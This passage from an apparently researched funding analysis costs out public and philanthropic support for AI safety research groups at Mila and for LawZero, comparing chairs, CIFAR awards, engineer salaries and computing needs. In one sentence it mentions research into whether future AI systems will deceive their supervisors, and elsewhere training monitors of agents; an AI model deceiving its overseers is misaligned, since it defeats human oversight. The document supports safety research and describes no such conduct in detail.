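| Chair money spent on safety | $0.57 million | 91% | 10% | 2% |
| June 2026 promises | $1.22 million | 196% | 22% | 4% |
| All three | $2.62 million | 420% | 47% | 8% |

On paper, the three sources could pay for four groups of ten but less than half of a programme of fifty. Even this is optimistic, because the four Catalyst awards that Mila's researchers won in 2025 were for one year each, and the $830,000 will continue only if CIFAR makes similar awards again. The new awards might come from the same $50 million, in which case the table counts some of the money twice.

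The table also treats the money as a single pool, but funders award it to many professors for different projects. A single professor might have an average chair ($114,000), a Catalyst award ($100,000) and a share of a new IVADO safety cluster ($81,000 to $163,000). She would then have $295,000 to $377,000 a year, or 47% to 60% of the cost of a group of ten.

Without the engineer and the server, her group would cost $384,000, so the higher figure would almost cover it. A well-funded professor can fund a group of students and postdocs with public money if she wins several competitions and uses shared computers. To add an engineer, she would probably need an ordinary research grant, help from Mila or a private donor.

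None of these sources could support an organisation the size of LawZero, which makes the separate promise from Canada and Germany important. LawZero expects up to $300 million, enough to run the 100-person organisation for more than nine years. If its staff and computing both tripled, the money would last about three years.

### Which assumptions matter most

The programme of fifty would cost about $4 million a year even if Mila could use public clusters for free. Matching a company's pay for engineers and managers would raise the cost to $8 million. The estimated $2.6 million in public money would not cover either amount.

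The answer depends more on how much of the available money governments and Mila choose to spend on safety. If the $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute is spread evenly over five years, it provides $10 million a year. The $650,000 in the estimate is 6.5% of that. Mila would need about 36% to pay for the programme of fifty without finding more money elsewhere. That would be a large share for one institute, since researchers across Canada can apply and the government might keep much of the money for its own staff.

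Quebec could make a bigger difference. If its latest grant provides $12 million a year, 46% of it would pay for the whole programme. Neither government would have to spend more, but Mila would have to take $5.6 million from operations, training and other research. Setting aside a smaller share might be easier to defend. About a quarter of Quebec's grant, or $2.9 million a year, would be enough if combined with the other public money.

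The cost of an organisation like LawZero depends mostly on how much computing it needs. Testing existing models might need only 200 servers, but training a monitor as capable as the best commercial models could take many more. With 2,000 servers, a 100-person organisation would cost about $174 million a year, and $300 million would last less than two years.

### Why public money might be enough

Universities already pay some of the most expensive people in Mila's safety research, so their salaries don't come out of Mila's own budget. A non-profit that had to hire five senior scientists at the assumed company rate would spend about $1.5 million a year on them, more than a quarter of the cost of the fifty-person programme. Professors also have long careers at their universities, so a good one can keep working on safety after a grant ends.

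University salaries lower the cost of safety research, but professors spend part of their time teaching, supervising students in other fields and doing administrative work, so five professors do less research than five full-time scientists. Professors also can't replace the engineers, who would cost the fifty-person programme about $1.7 million a year.

The freedom that comes with a chair is useful for safety research, because AI systems change quickly and important problems may emerge after the professor applies. Robert Asselin, who heads the research university group U15 Canada, told University Affairs that the federal strategy "doubles down" on the research and talent that made Canada a leader in AI.

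An average chair provides $114,000 a year, which pays for one postdoc and one doctoral student and leaves about $3,600. The professor who holds it can move those two people to a new safety problem without asking anyone, but can't start a new team with the money.

Public computing strengthens the argument for public funding because many safety experiments use existing open models and don't need the enormous clusters that companies use for training. Mila's contract with Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) will pay for a new cluster, and in AI for All, ISED promised a large public supercomputer for researchers and smaller companies.

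ISED doesn't expect the supercomputer to be ready until 2031. Until then, safety researchers will have to share the clusters with everyone else, and they may wait longest just after a new model comes out, when their results would be most useful. More computing also won't give them access to the internal workings of a commercial model, which only the company that owns it can provide.

### Why it might not be

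Much of the federal money Mila receives directly is for helping businesses adopt AI. Hemmadi reports that, according to the institutes, these programmes have involved 1,856 companies, which contributed $37 million of their own. That averages about $20,000 per company. A company might pay that much for help with a product, but it has little reason to spend it on studying whether future AI systems will deceive their supervisors.

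Businesses increasingly want proof that AI is safe. The Logic reported that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. Andrew Forde, who heads AI research at KPMG Canada, told the publication that a lack of trust was holding companies back and the problem was getting worse. A company that can't insure an AI agent might pay Mila to test it, and the researchers could use the same methods to study more dangerous failures. This work would mostly support broad AI safety, but some of the research on monitoring agents could also help with advanced systems.

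Small one-year grants are also a problem because they give postdocs little time to get results. CIFAR can reasonably answer that small awards let it try many ideas and find new people. According to Brooks, it calls the postdocs in the first round AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellows and wants them to form a research community. But starting with small awards works only if the best projects can get larger, longer grants afterwards. Otherwise CIFAR will train researchers who then take jobs in other fields or at AI companies.

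Some of them will move to companies anyway for the pay. At the assumed rates, an engineer who stays in a publicly funded programme gives up $130,000 in salary a year. The AI institutes told Ottawa in 2025 that more chairs would make researchers think twice before accepting an aggressive foreign offer. That might be true of professors, but chairs do much less to keep engineers, who can't hold them.

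Public employers don't have to match every offer, because some people will accept less money to choose their research, publish freely or work on a problem they think is important. In its 2025 budget, the federal government also announced a $1.7 billion strategy to attract talent, which it describes in AI for All as complementing its AI measures. Mila could benefit if the strategy brings experienced safety researchers to Montreal, but the government hasn't reserved any of the money or recruits for AI safety.

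Short funding terms and political change may be the most serious obstacles to a programme of fifty. Mila couldn't responsibly offer 12 engineers long contracts if most of the money came from annual awards. A government can also lose interest. Ottawa left the institutes' request out of the November 2025 budget, and they waited seven months to learn that the chairs programme would continue.

The programme continued through several elections and changes of minister, but that doesn't guarantee steady funding for a team. A delay of a few months may not affect a national programme much, while an engineer without a contract will find another job. Foundations also change their priorities, and professors have no vote in their decisions.

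### Sharing the cost with foundations

In the programme of fifty, public money could pay for the students, postdocs and managers, and foundations could pay for most of the cost of the engineers and servers. The students, postdocs and managers would cost about $2 million a year, including their share of other costs. The estimated $2.6 million in public money would cover this and leave about $600,000 towards the engineers and servers, which would cost another $3.5 million. Foundations would need to provide the remaining $2.9 million or so a year.

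It seems possible that foundations could fund a safety programme with five professors. Mila raised nearly $2 million in private donations in 2024–25 for Bengio's work on safety and policy, about two-thirds of what the programme would need each year. Five years of support would cost foundations $14.7 million, a little over a third of what donors gave LawZero to start. But those donors were backing one famous scientist with his own plan, and they might be less interested in five professors with several approaches.

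Foundations could also pay for urgent work. If a new model started behaving unexpectedly, a donor could fund a few engineers within weeks, while a professor applying to a public competition might wait several months for an answer. If the problem turned out to be important, the professor could then apply for public money to train students on it.

LawZero's history doesn't entirely fit this division of labour. Private donors paid first, and foundations were better at taking that early risk. Governments then promised the much larger sum LawZero needed to expand, and only they have so far offered enough to pay for a large organisation and its computers.

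Mila could use the same sequence on a smaller scale. A foundation might pay about $1.3 million for three engineers and two servers for two years. If their experiments produced good results, Mila could present those results as evidence when asking Quebec or the Canadian AI Safety Institute to take over the cost. Public funding could then keep the team together after the foundation stopped paying.

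The handover from foundation to government funding is the hardest part. If a foundation paying for the programme's 12 engineers withdrew before a government agreed to replace it, Mila would have to find about $1.7 million a year for their pay alone or let them go. Mila could reduce that risk by asking the foundation to set aside the final year's salaries at the start. That would give it a year to apply for public money, although Quebec's last renewal took almost that long.
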